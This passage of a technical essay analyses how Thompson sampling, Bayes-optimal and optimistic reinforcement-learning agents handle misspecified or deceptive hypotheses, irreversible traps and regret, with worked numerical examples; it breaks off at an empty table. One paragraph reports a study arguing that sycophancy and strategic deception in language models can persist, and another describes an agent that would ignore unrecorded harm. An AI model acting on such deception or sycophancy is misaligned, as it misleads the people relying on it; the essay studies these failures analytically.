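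Suppose the early rewards happen to favour A again, and the agent keeps pulling arm 1. B loses weight, but T and A make the same prediction for arm 1, so rewards from that arm cannot change the ratio of their weights. Once B's weight is close to zero, T's is $0.01/0.505$, or about 0.02, so the agent draws T and tries arm 2 about once in 50 pulls. A typical reward there multiplies the odds of T against A by about 7.4, so two such pulls make their weights roughly equal. Further pulls of arm 2 drive A's weight towards zero. The agent settles on arm 2 whatever weight B still has, because arm 2 is also the better arm under B.

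The agent draws hypotheses at random both with and without T, so the random draw alone is not the cure. Forced exploration does not help either. Suppose the agent without T usually pulls the arm with the higher expected reward, but makes a random choice 10% of the time. While it favours arm 1, it pulls arm 2 once in 20 steps and sees an average reward of 2 where A predicts 0. The average drift is still

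$$0.95 \times 0.5 - 0.05 \times 2 = 0.375$$

towards A. The agent keeps seeing evidence that A is badly wrong about arm 2, but B is wrong about arm 1, where 19 of every 20 rewards come from. In this example the agent would need to act at random more than 40% of the time to reverse the drift. It lacks a hypothesis on which arm 1 pays 1 and arm 2 pays 2, and no amount of data can supply one.

Realizability therefore solves the problem because the agent can draw the true hypothesis, which sends it to arm 2. A false hypothesis can sometimes do the same. For example, one with means 1 and 1.5 matches A on arm 1 and also sends the agent to arm 2. But a hypothesis that is only close to the truth may not be enough. If its means are 0.9 and 2, each pull of arm 1 lowers its log-likelihood relative to A by 0.005 on average. If the agent hasn't drawn it within 2,000 pulls, its odds against A have typically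 shrunk by a factor of about 22,000. Only the true hypothesis is sure to keep its weight whatever the agent does.

This also limits what Thompson sampling can do against a deceptive hypothesis. With the dogmatic prior, the true environment keeps some weight, so the agent eventually samples it. If the designer leaves the true environment out, a forbidding hypothesis can come to dominate the posterior without a special prior, provided it accurately predicts the results of the actions the agent takes while the alternatives make small errors.

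### More than two hypotheses

For a larger finite class, Dai and colleagues choose one hypothesis as a reference and track the log-odds of each of the others against it. With $M$ hypotheses this gives a vector of $M-1$ numbers. For each hypothesis $j$, let $d_j$ be the average change in this vector when the agent takes the action that $j$ recommends. The average change at any moment is

$$\sum_{j} w_j\, d_j$$

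where $w_j$ is the current weight of hypothesis $j$. In the two-arm example this is the expression $0.5p - 2(1-p)$.

If no choice of weights makes the sum zero, all the vectors $d_j$ have a positive component in some common direction, and the weights approach a state in which at least one hypothesis has zero weight. If some choice makes the sum zero, that balance may be stable, so that the agent keeps switching among all the hypotheses, or unstable, so that some of them drop out. Dai and colleagues give two conditions that each guarantee a stable balance. One requires the drift to point back towards the balance from everywhere else, and the other combines a condition on the matrix of drifts with a limit on the noise. When hypotheses drop out, the same tests apply to the remaining ones. The process can end with a single hypothesis or with a small group among which the agent switches forever,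 and chance may decide which outcome occurs.

If the entries of the drift vectors are random, independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that a balance exists for $M$ hypotheses is $2^{1-M}$, which is one half for two hypotheses but only 1 in 512 for ten. This suggests that a large misspecified class usually loses most of its members, although a designer's hypotheses are not random and may err in related ways.

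The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some classes satisfy none of them. The analysis also covers only finite classes and single pulls, without hidden states, long plans or traps. No comparable classification exists for the general setting. But bandits are a special case of general environments, so the two-arm example shows that the convergence theorem needs either realizability or another assumption in its place.

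### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists who study how people learn in games call such an outcome a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Fudenberg and Levine defined in 1993. In this equilibrium, each player's beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. An agent that believes A and pulls arm 1 for ever fits this definition.

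Esponda and Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium also allows beliefs that are wrong about what the agent does see. The agent's action must be optimal under its belief, and the belief must fit the data from that action at least as well as any other hypothesis the agent can hold. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the fit, and is smaller when the predicted distribution is closer to the true one. Dai and colleagues show that both possible endpoints of the self-confirming regime are Berk-Nash equilibria. The self-defeating regime has no such endpoint, because no single action and belief meet both conditions.

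*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) extends the concept to environments with changing states and adds a stricter version for behaviour that persists when the agent experiments. Settling on A seems to meet the stricter version, since A kept gaining weight even when the agent chose at random 10% of the time.

An agent can also stay in a false equilibrium when its hypothesis class contains the truth. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study a Bayes-optimal agent that chooses a number $x$ and observes an outcome $\alpha + \beta x$ plus noise, without knowing $\alpha$ or $\beta$. In one example, a firm chooses how much to shift its advertising and pays a cost of $x^2/2$, so its best choice is $x = \beta$. Suppose both true values are 10. A firm that believes $\alpha = 26$ and $\beta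 = 8$ chooses $x = 8$ and expects sales of 90, which is also the true average at $x = 8$. The firm earns 58 per period, but it could earn 60 by choosing $x = 10$.

To notice the error, the firm would have to vary $x$ enough to learn the slope. But near such a belief, a discounting agent finds further variation hardly worth the lost reward. Kaji and colleagues prove that for every discount factor below one, an optimal agent whose prior is concentrated near a false equilibrium of this type can stay near it with probability arbitrarily close to one. Under their regularity conditions, no strategy that has a positive chance of learning the true values can be optimal for a discounting agent. They contrast this with Thompson sampling, which may eventually find the best action without making the best use of the time before then.

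The two results have different causes. The firm considers the true hypothesis but stops experimenting, while the bandit agent experiments as long as it has doubts but has no true hypothesis among those it considers. Thompson sampling fixes the lack of experimentation, but it doesn't supply a missing true hypothesis.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same economic theory to language models. It treats a model as an agent that acts optimally given false beliefs about the world, and argues that sycophancy and strategic deception can persist because the resulting data support those beliefs. The paper reports that tests on six model families match the predicted patterns. It proposes changing what a model can believe, rather than only its rewards. The bandit shows why changing rewards alone can fail. Once the agent has settled on A, raising the true mean of arm 2 from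 2 to 100 does not affect its behaviour, because it no longer pulls that arm. Even if a language model's behaviour fits the theory, the model may not hold and update beliefs as the theory assumes.

### Agents that only approximate the posterior

Computing the exact posterior is practical only for simple classes, so most applications of Thompson sampling approximate it. An approximation can have the same effect as a missing hypothesis. In the door example, if the sampler always returned the most probable hypothesis, the agent would draw B every time, even though G has a weight of 0.05. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) warns that approximation errors can make an agent explore too little or too much.

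Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PFN-TS*, bound the cost of such errors for bandits in which the agent sees some information before each choice. Their sampler uses a neural network trained on a wide range of artificial datasets. Over $T$ rounds, its expected regret is at most that of exact Thompson sampling plus

$$2B \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t$$

$2B$ is an upper bound on the expected difference in reward between any two actions, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest possible distance between the two samplers' action probabilities in round $t$. The factor $T-t+1$ appears because one different action can change all the data that follow. With a constant error of 0.001, this term exceeds the largest possible regret after 2,000 rounds, which makes the bound vacuous. The bound also assumes a form of realizability, because it averages over environments drawn from the prior that the network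 imitates. In experiments, the method still had the best average rank on nonlinear test problems.

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built a Thompson sampling agent from three language models. One describes in words what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, another writes a hypothesis that fits this description, and the third acts on that hypothesis. They first tested the agent on a five-armed bandit in which one arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. In 20 trials of 100 pulls each, the result depended heavily on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. At a temperature of 1 or below, the sampled hypothesis often simply favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and they expect regret to grow linearly over longer runs. At 1.2, the agent had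 lower regret than standard Thompson sampling over the 100 pulls. In a three-state version of RiverSwim, an agent built on GPT-4o failed, while one built on the stronger o1-mini did about as well as the standard algorithm in 40 trials. When the river was longer, the o1-mini agent had planning problems too.

In Arumugam and Griffiths's last bandit test, the agent had 20 turns to resolve a customer's problem by asking questions or suggesting solutions. GPT-4o wrote the agent's prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities. The agent often succeeded, but sometimes the true solution was not on the list, and the algorithm has no way to handle this. When they gave GPT-4o the true solution as one possibility among others and let it assign the probability, the agent did far better than the other language-model agents in the comparison.

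## What a deceptive hypothesis can do once it is sampled

The customer-service agent did better once the true solution was on its list, because it could then draw that solution, but it could still draw any of the false ones. Even with realizability and an exact posterior, an agent can sample a false hypothesis next if that hypothesis fits the history.

### What control means

A hypothesis has control during a block if the agent follows that hypothesis's best policy throughout the block. Thompson sampling gives control to one hypothesis at a time, and the others have no influence on the agent's actions until the next draw. If the agent draws G, it opens the door, even if G has a weight of only 0.001 and the remaining 99.9% of the weight predicts ruin. Aslanides and colleagues describe this as testing hypotheses one at a time, with a long commitment to each.

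A hypothesis's posterior weight determines how likely it is to be sampled, but not how long it then controls the agent, because the designer fixes the block lengths in advance. A block of 459 steps, the effective horizon at a discount factor of 0.99, covers nearly all of the total weight that the agent's discounting gives to future rewards.

How much harm the hypothesis does in that time depends on the true environment. If the agent ends the block in as good a position as it started, it has lost at most the rewards of 459 steps. If the agent has done something irreversible, it keeps losing reward after it stops following the hypothesis, even once the hypothesis's weight has dropped to zero.

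### The same hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture

A Bayes-optimal agent never hands over control in this way, because it evaluates every plan with the average of all hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis $\nu$ has weight $w$, and let $V_{\text{rest}}$ be the value that the other hypotheses, averaged by weight, give to some plan. The mixture then gives the plan the value

$$V_\xi = (1-w)\,V_{\text{rest}} + w\,V_\nu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |V_\xi - V_{\text{rest}}| = w\,|V_\nu - V_{\text{rest}}| \le w$$

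The last step holds because values lie between 0 and 1. So $\nu$ shifts the estimate for any plan by at most $w$. It can change the agent's choice between two plans only if their values under the other hypotheses differ by at most $w/(1-w)$, which is about 0.001 for $w = 0.001$.

Suppose B is true and has a weight of 0.999, while G has 0.001. For the Bayes-optimal agent, opening the door is worth 0.001 and staying is worth 0.5, so it never opens the door. A Thompson sampling agent draws G with probability 0.001 in each block, and the weights do not change while the door is closed. The probability that it opens the door within 1,000 blocks is

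$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The probability is 0.993 within 5,000 blocks and approaches 1 as the agent continues. An optimistic agent acts on whichever plausible hypothesis predicts the most reward, so it would open the door immediately if it considered G plausible.

Over a single block, the two agents look almost equally safe, with values in the true world of 0.5 for the Bayes-optimal agent and about 0.4995 for the Thompson sampling agent. Over many blocks they differ, because the Bayes-optimal agent makes the same comparison each time and always stays, while the Thompson sampling agent takes a new one-in-a-thousand risk with every draw. Discounting hides this difference because the Thompson sampling agent waits 999 blocks on average before it draws G. At 459 steps per block, that is about 459,000 steps, far beyond the effective horizon.

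### A bound on the share of blocks

False hypotheses cannot expect to gain on the truth, and this limits how often the agent draws them. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ has prior weight $\delta$, and a set $D$ of deceptive hypotheses has total prior weight $\varepsilon$ (a different quantity from the $\varepsilon$ in the effective horizon). After a history $h$, the odds of $D$ against the truth are

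$$O(h) = \sum_{\nu \in D} \frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\mu \mid h)} = \sum_{\nu \in D} \frac{w(\nu)}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\nu(h)}{\mu(h)}$$

Evidence changes these odds only through the ratios $\nu(h)/\mu(h)$. Suppose an action yields a reward with true probability 0.5, and $\nu$ assigns that reward a probability of 0.6. A reward multiplies the ratio by 1.2, and no reward multiplies it by 0.8. Each happens half the time, so the average factor is 1.

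The same holds for whole histories. Let $\mu^\pi(h)$ be the probability of $h$ when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. For histories of a fixed length that can occur in $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nu(h)}{\mu(h)}\right] = \sum_h \mu^\pi(h)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\mu(h)} = \sum_h \nu^\pi(h) \le 1$$

The expected odds therefore never exceed the prior odds $\varepsilon/\delta$. Since the weight of $D$ is at most its odds, the agent's average probability of drawing from $D$ is at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ in any block. On average, the agent follows a deceptive hypothesis in at most that share of the blocks.

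The convergence proof uses the same fact to keep the truth's weight away from zero. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the inverse of that weight, which is one plus the odds against the truth, to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The paper does not apply this to Thompson sampling, but the extension needs only the two observations above.

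With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the agent samples a deceptive hypothesis in at most 1% of the blocks on average. The chance is 0.2% in the first block and can rise as the agent learns, because evidence that eliminates harmless false hypotheses increases the weight of those that still fit the data. If only the truth and $D$ survive, with their original odds, $D$ has a weight of $0.002/0.202$, or just under 1%. A slightly sharper version of the bound, $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\delta)$, gives the same figure.

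In a single run, $D$ may do better than average by luck. But the probability that its odds ever grow by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$. In this example the odds start at 0.01, so the chance that $D$ ever becomes as probable as the truth is at most 1%.

If $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as $\delta$, the bound is vacuous because it allows deceptive hypotheses to be sampled in every block. The sharper version still allows them half the blocks or more. Under a universal prior, a single deceptive hypothesis is enough to meet this condition if its program is no longer than that of the true environment. Bengio and colleagues note a similar weakness in one of their own bounds on the probability of harm, which can be far above 1 because it divides by the prior weight of the truth.

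The argument also works from any later point, with the current weights in place of the prior ones. Once the agent has refuted most of the simple false hypotheses, the bound may be useful even if it was too weak to be useful at the start. But a forbidding hypothesis that has predicted everything as well as the truth still has its original odds relative to the truth. The agent cannot calculate the bound, because it does not know which hypothesis is true.

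Limiting deceptive draws to a small share of the blocks offers little safety if a single one can cause disaster. The chance of at least one deceptive draw in $N$ blocks is at most $N\varepsilon/\delta$. In the door example, with odds of 1 to 999 for G, this bound is about 0.1 for 100 blocks, but from 999 blocks onwards it is at least 1 and therefore uninformative. The bound stays below 1% over a million blocks only if the odds are below one in a hundred million.

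### Luring hypotheses

When the agent acts on a luring hypothesis, it tests the hypothesis's false prediction of reward. In a deterministic environment, one missing reward reduces the hypothesis's weight to zero, so the agent samples it only once. Noise slows this, but a block usually still contains enough evidence to discredit the hypothesis. If a hypothesis gives an action a 0.6 chance of reward and the true chance is 0.5, a typical block of 459 attempts lowers the hypothesis's odds relative to the truth by a factor of about 12,000.

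The agent finishes the block even if the sampled hypothesis is refuted partway through, so it may keep following that hypothesis through histories to which the hypothesis gave probability zero. The actions it recommends there may be arbitrarily bad, because nothing the agent saw before sampling the hypothesis tested them.

If the false prediction only wastes a block in which the agent could have earned 0.5 per step, the agent loses about 230 units of reward, once. If B is true and the agent acts on G, the first reward of 0 refutes G, but by then the door is open. The weight of G affects only how long it takes for this to happen.

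A Bayes-optimal agent in the same room never refutes G, so the false hypothesis keeps its weight of 0.001 forever. This does the agent no harm, because the weight is too small to change its choice.

### Forbidding hypotheses

If G is true, B is a forbidding hypothesis, and the evidence against it comes only from blocks that it does not control. With a weight of 0.95 on B, the agent obeys it for an average of

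$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19$$

blocks before its first test. That is about 8,700 steps, during which it forgoes about 4,360 units of reward.

The prior odds of B against G are also 19. A bound of 19 on the share of blocks is uninformative, because a share can't exceed 1, but here 19 is the average total number of blocks that B controls. With a weight of 0.001, B would control only about 0.001 blocks on average, or less than half a step. A forbidding hypothesis therefore needs a large weight to do much damage, unlike a luring hypothesis that leads into a trap.

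The loss can still become permanent if the opportunity does not last. Suppose the door locks for good at step 5,000. With blocks of 459 steps, the agent makes 11 draws before then, and the chance that all of them return B is $0.95^{11}$, or about 0.57. If they do, the agent never gets the reward behind the door, simply because it stayed where it was.

An agent that explores through random actions may never test a deceptive hypothesis. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, a blog post in favour of Thompson sampling, Garrabrant (2022) considers a false hypothesis under which wolves eat anyone who takes a certain action. An agent that acts at random with probability $1/t$ on day $t$ makes infinitely many random choices. But suppose the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and agrees with the truth on all other days. If there are two actions and the agent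 otherwise avoids the wolves, the chance that it never takes the forbidden action on any of those days is about 0.29. For a Thompson sampling agent that draws every day, the chance of drawing the true hypothesis stays constant across those days until it tests the false one, so it eventually does.

### Delayed hypotheses

A delayed hypothesis keeps its prior odds against the truth until the date of its predicted change. *AIXIjs* gives the example that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent may sample such a hypothesis many times without harm, although the policy that is optimal under it may include preparing for the change.

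Once the date has passed, the hypothesis behaves like a luring or forbidding one. A thousand safe steps in the room do not protect the agent against D, the hypothesis that the door becomes safe to open at step 1,000, because D also predicted that those steps would be safe.

When the agent refutes one delayed hypothesis, others with later dates remain. Suppose a lever only wastes the block in which the agent tries it. The true hypothesis predicts this and has a prior weight of 0.9. For each $k$, another hypothesis predicts that the lever will start to give large rewards in block $k$, and has a prior weight of $\frac{0.1}{k(k+1)}$. The weights of these delayed hypotheses add up to 0.1.

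A failed test in block $s$ refutes every hypothesis whose date has passed and leaves a total prior weight of $\frac{0.1}{s+1}$ on those with later dates. As more of these dates pass, the chance that the agent tests again in a given block rises towards about $\frac{1}{9(s+1)}$. After a failure in block 100, this limit is 1/910, and the agent has an even chance of trying the lever again by about block 960. After a failure in block 10,000, it has an even chance of trying again by about block 95,000. Each wait is typically several times as long as all the time before it.

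The length of these waits is determined by the tail of the prior, which is the total weight of the hypotheses with dates beyond a given block. If each later date had half the weight of the one before, the chance of a new test after a failure in block 20 would never exceed about one in nine million per block. A universal prior has a much heavier tail because a short program can specify an enormous number, such as a change at step $10^{100}$.

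Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a system learns about harm from a signal. Under one hypothesis, the signal shows that harm has occurred, and under the other, the recording hypothesis, it shows that somebody recorded harm. While the recording process works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so their odds stay at the prior odds. When it fails, the data follow the recording hypothesis, so the evidence counts against the one the designers wanted the system to learn. The odds bound doesn't help, because it protects the hypothesis that generates the data, which is the recording hypothesis. If a Thompson sampling agent drew that hypothesis and tried to avoid harm as the hypothesis defines it, it would have no reason to avoid unrecorded harm.

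### Why convergence does not prevent a late disaster

The convergence theorem limits the probability of a serious mistake at each late step, but not the probability of making one at some point after that step, which can be much higher. After a failed test in block 10,000, the chance that the agent tries the lever in any particular later block is at most about 1 in 90,000, yet it probably tries the lever again within the next 90,000 blocks or so. If the lever led into a trap, a single attempt would be enough to trap the agent.

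The theorem also does not cover losses that the agent can no longer do anything about. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) divides regret at period $n$ into three parts. The first is the reward the agent has already lost. The second, state regret, is the future loss from being in a worse position than an informed agent would have reached, even if the agent makes the best choices from now on. The third, residual regret, is the loss from choices that the agent could still improve, and this is the part that goes to zero under asymptotic optimality.

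In their example, the agent must choose between two states, and it can never leave the one it enters. It samples the wrong hypothesis and enters the worse state. The agent learns the truth from its first reward there, so it makes the best available choice from then on and has no residual regret. But it earns only 0.5 per step, while an informed agent would have entered the other state and earned 1. The agent falls behind by another 0.5 at every step.

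If B is true and G has a weight of 0.001, the agent at the door starts a block with a residual regret of about 0.0005, on the same normalised scale as before, and a state regret of zero. After the agent opens the door, the residual regret is zero and the state regret is 0.5. The expected residual regret after $n$ blocks is about $0.0005 \times 0.999^n$, which goes to zero because the agent is more and more likely to have opened the door.

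Adelman and colleagues prove that the expected residual regret of Thompson sampling falls exponentially, but under assumptions that exclude such cases. Every action must be informative about the unknown parameter, so staying in the room would have to reveal something about what lies behind the door. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent traps.

### Control in proportion to weight

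Giving each hypothesis control in proportion to its weight may still be a reasonable way to limit its influence. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 controls about one block in a thousand, and loses that share if its predictions fail. Garrabrant supports a similar view by comparing three decision rules in a model where the agent considers only the next reward and can draw a new hypothesis every day.

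The first rule chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all hypotheses. The second, plurality, lets each hypothesis vote for its favourite action in proportion to its weight and takes the action with the most votes. The third is Thompson sampling, which Garrabrant derives from a different kind of average. For each hypothesis, take the probability $p_i$ that the agent chooses that hypothesis's favourite action. The rule maximises the geometric mean of these probabilities, with the weights $w_i$ as exponents:

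$$\prod_i p_i^{\,w_i}$$

If B has a weight of 0.999 and G has 0.001, the score is highest, at about 0.992, when the agent stays with probability 0.999 and opens the door with probability 0.001. An agent that always stays scores zero, because it never takes the best action under G. Maximizing the geometric mean therefore gives every hypothesis a share of the actions, which Garrabrant describes as a form of fairness or proportional representation.

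When rewards have no upper limit, voting in proportion to weight has a clear advantage over averaging: it is less vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a very unlikely hypothesis determines an agent's choice by predicting an enormous reward. Garrabrant makes this point about plurality, but it also applies to Thompson sampling. The table shows what each rule does at the door if G has a weight of 0.001.

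| Rule | G promises a reward of 1 | G promises a reward of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Never opens | Opens at once |
| Plurality | Never opens | Never opens |
| Thompson sampling | Opens with probability 0.001 per draw | Opens with probability 0.001 per draw |

In the general theory, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the case in the last column cannot occur. One hypothesis can already shift a Bayes-optimal agent's estimates by at most $w$. Thompson sampling's advantage there is that it tests forbidden actions, which neither of the other rules does at the door.

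Garrabrant argues for convergence much as Leike does, saying that hypotheses that keep recommending wrong actions lose weight relative to the truth until they have no influence. This is a good argument when the agent can use what it learns in later choices. Garrabrant says that considering only the next reward amounts to assuming high-quality feedback about the goal, and calls this a substantial philosophical assumption. In the door example, the feedback is immediate and perfectly clear, but the agent can't use it once the door is open.

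Irreversible actions can also make a hypothesis's effect on the world disproportionate to its weight. If B is true and G has a weight of 0.001, the agent draws G in at most one block, but it cannot close the door again afterward. On average, the door is open for about 37% of the first 1,000 blocks and about 90% of the first 10,000. Once the door is open, the agent is certain of B and follows it in every later block, but no action B recommends can bring back the reward.

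Limiting the influence of each false hypothesis also does not limit their combined influence. A commenter on Garrabrant's post imagines a suitcase with a six-digit lock. On each turn, a correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess is worth 1, and passing is worth 9. Each of the million combinations is a separate hypothesis. Passing is not the best action under any of them, like the safe arm in the bandit problems of Leike and colleagues, so a Thompson sampling agent never passes. If it does not repeat wrong guesses, it makes about 500,000 of them on average and loses about 4 million units compared with passing. At the start, each false hypothesis has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, but the chance of sampling one of the false hypotheses is 999,999 in a million.

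The commenter adds that the agent would decline if a single hypothesis treated the combination as random. Garrabrant's rule takes an ordinary average within each hypothesis and a geometric one between hypotheses, so the agent's choices depend on where the designer draws the boundaries between hypotheses. If G and B are separate hypotheses, the agent eventually opens the door. If the designer merges them into one hypothesis with a 0.001 chance of a good outcome, the agent never opens it. The agent's beliefs about the door are the same in both cases, so they don't determine how much control G should have. Garrabrant thinks the right boundary depends on context and offers no general rule for choosing it.

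Proportional control is therefore a reasonable limit when a mistake affects only one block and the agent can correct it in the next. For irreversible actions, a designer could require that the action be acceptable under other plausible hypotheses as well as the sampled one. If B were among those hypotheses, the agent would keep the door closed if B were true, but it would also keep it closed if G were true.

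## Optimistic agents act on the hypothesis that promises most

An optimistic agent acts on the plausible hypothesis under which it could earn the most, so it opens the door immediately, even if it thinks G is very unlikely. Sunehag and Hutter extended this rule from Markov decision processes to general environments in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). For finite classes of hypotheses, they proved a stronger guarantee than the one Leike and colleagues later proved for Thompson sampling.

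### The rule in deterministic environments

The agent starts with a finite class of deterministic hypotheses that includes the truth. It needs no prior weights and makes no random draws.

1. Among the hypotheses that fit the whole history, choose the one with the highest attainable value. A fixed order breaks ties.
2. Follow the best policy under that hypothesis. After each step, remove every hypothesis that the new percept contradicts.
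3. When a percept contradicts the chosen hypothesis, return to line 1.

The optimistic agent drops a hypothesis at its first wrong prediction, whereas a Thompson sampling agent keeps following its hypothesis until the end of the block. The optimistic agent may never discover that its hypothesis is false, because it never does anything that would expose the error, but the proof shows that this does no harm.

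Each contradiction removes at least one hypothesis from a finite class, and no percept contradicts the true hypothesis. So after some step the class stops changing, and the agent keeps its last choice, $\nu$, forever.

The proof also requires $\nu$ to remain the most promising hypothesis for as long as it survives. Suppose the agent chose $\nu$ at step $t$, and at a later step $s$ another surviving hypothesis $\rho$ promised more. Both predicted every percept between $t$ and $s$ correctly, so they agree on the rewards between those steps. Under $\rho$, following $\nu$'s best policy until $s$ and $\rho$'s best policy afterwards would have been worth more at step $t$ than anything $\nu$ promised, so the agent would not have chosen $\nu$. This argument relies on geometric discounting, under which an agent ranks future plans in the same order at every step.

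From then on, the agent receives exactly the rewards that $\nu$ predicts. The true environment $\mu$ is still in the class, and its attainable value can't exceed that of $\nu$, since the agent would otherwise have chosen $\mu$. Writing $\pi_\nu$ for the best policy under $\nu$, we get

$$V_\mu^{\pi_\nu}(h) = V_\nu^*(h) \ge V_\mu^*(h)$$

No policy can earn more than $V_\mu^*(h)$ in the true environment, so both sides are equal and the agent is optimal.

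A Bayes-optimal agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate too, but it may still underrate the policies it avoids. An optimistic agent can't make this mistake, because under every surviving hypothesis, including the true one, the avoided policies are worth at most the value that the agent already receives.

### How many bad steps

Call a step bad if the agent's value at that step is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable value. If no contradiction lies within the next effective horizon, the agent will collect nearly everything the hypothesis promised, so the current step is not bad. Bad steps therefore occur only within one effective horizon before a contradiction, and the number of hypotheses limits the number of contradictions. For a class $\mathcal{M}$ of hypotheses, Sunehag and Hutter obtain a bound of

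$$|\mathcal{M}|\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

bad steps over the agent's whole life. With 10 environments, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 460 steps. They do not normalise values, so the highest possible value here is 10 and the tolerance is 1% of it. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, replace the number of hypotheses by that number minus one, because the truth never meets a contradiction. The bound then falls to about 414 steps.

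Thompson sampling has no comparable bound in general environments. But the optimist's bound does not specify when the bad steps occur, and a delayed hypothesis may not be contradicted until step one million. It also counts bad steps without measuring how much reward they lose. If B is true, the optimist at the door makes only one bad step, opening the door, but loses all later reward. Sunehag and Hutter warn that an agent could become optimal in this sense by destroying itself.

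In the worst case, the number of bad steps has to grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses. The 2015 paper gives a smaller bound when hypotheses share parts, which it calls laws. A law predicts some features of the next percept, and if one of its predictions is wrong, every hypothesis that contains the law is ruled out. In the paper's example, a percept consists of $m$ binary features that never change. There are $2^m$ such environments but only $2m$ laws, one for each possible value of each feature. For $m = 10$, with the same discount factor and tolerance, the bound drops from about 47,000 bad steps to about 460.

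### Noisy environments

In a noisy environment, a false hypothesis may never assign probability zero to what the agent sees. Sunehag and Hutter therefore remove a hypothesis when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. The agent chooses a hypothesis again at every step, because the one that predicts the most reward can now change even when none is removed.

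This test may remove the truth by bad luck. By the same inequality that limits the odds of deceptive hypotheses, any one false hypothesis ever becomes $1/z$ times as likely as the truth with probability at most $z$. The truth therefore survives with probability at least

$$1 - z\,(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$$

With 10 hypotheses, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 for $z = 0.01$ and 0.991 for $z = 0.001$. The stricter guarantee makes the agent slower to remove hypotheses that promise too much reward. For example, if a hypothesis predicts a reward with probability 0.6 and the true probability is 0.5, the agent typically needs about 230 attempts to remove it at $z = 0.01$ and about 340 at $z = 0.001$.

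If the agent never removes the true hypothesis, its value eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best attainable value and stays there. With probability one, each false hypothesis either has its likelihood relative to the truth go to zero, and the agent removes it, or its predictions under the agent's policy converge to the true ones. The remaining hypotheses then nearly agree about the value of the agent's policy. That value is close to the highest value attainable under any of them, which is at least the highest value attainable under the true hypothesis.

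### Why the class must be finite or compact

In an infinite class, an optimistic agent may never run out of new hypotheses that predict high reward. In Cohen, Catt and Hutter's example, action 0 always yields a reward of 0.5, and each hypothesis $\nu_i$ predicts that action 1 will start to yield 1 at step $i$. Suppose action 1 never yields any reward. At step 0, the optimist takes action 1 because $\nu_0$ predicts a reward of 1 at every step, and it gets nothing. At step 1, $\nu_1$ predicts the same from then on, so the optimist tries action 1 again, and it continues this way forever without earning any reward. The Bayes-optimal and Thompson sampling agents do better here because they use prior weights, which are smaller for hypotheses with later starting steps, while the optimist considers only the predicted reward.

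An optimistic agent can also handle some infinite classes, because finitely many representatives come close to every member. Sunehag and Hutter call these classes compact, and one example is the class of all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. The agent can apply the rule for finite classes to the representatives and come within a preset tolerance of the optimum. To get arbitrarily close, it must use the whole class, where some false hypothesis will usually fit the noise better than the true one does. The agent would then probably remove the true hypothesis, so it also keeps every hypothesis within a certain distance of a plausible one and lets this distance shrink to zero.

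For countable classes, the agent in the 2015 paper starts with a few hypotheses and adds the others one at a time. A budget that grows without limit determines how fast it may add them. With a budget of $\sqrt{t}$, the agent has considered at most 1,000 hypotheses by step one million. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the share of steps with mistakes then goes to zero in deterministic environments. They state the theorem for an agent that values only the next reward, and sketch how to extend it to longer horizons. A budget that grows more slowly means fewer mistakes in the long run, but a longer wait before the agent adds the true hypothesis. For noisy environments, they have no such result about the share of steps with mistakes, because each added hypothesis can start a very long stretch of conflicting predictions.

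### Promise and weight

Suppose a lure has weight $w$ and promises a value $v$ for some irreversible plan. Every other hypothesis predicts 0 for that plan, and a safe alternative is worth $s$ under all of them. If $v$ exceeds $s$, the three rules treat the lure as follows:

- A Bayes-optimal agent follows it only if $w \times v$ exceeds $s$.
- A Thompson sampling agent follows it with probability $w$ in each block.
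- An optimistic agent follows it at once if the lure is plausible and nothing else promises more.

Bayes-optimal, optimistic and Thompson sampling agents can differ even in which promising hypothesis they follow. Suppose a room has two doors, opening either one is irreversible, and staying has a value of 0.5. One hypothesis, with weight 0.6, predicts a value of 0.9 behind the left door and 0 behind the right. Another, with weight 0.01, predicts 0.95 behind the right door and 0 behind the left. A third, with weight 0.39, predicts 0 behind both. The Bayes-optimal agent opens the left door, which has a value of 0.54 under the mixture. The optimistic agent opens the right door because 0.95 is the highest value that any hypothesis predicts. In its first block, Thompson sampling opens the left door with probability 0.6, opens the right door with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays.

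| Hypothesis | Bayes-optimal agent | Thompson sampling agent | Optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
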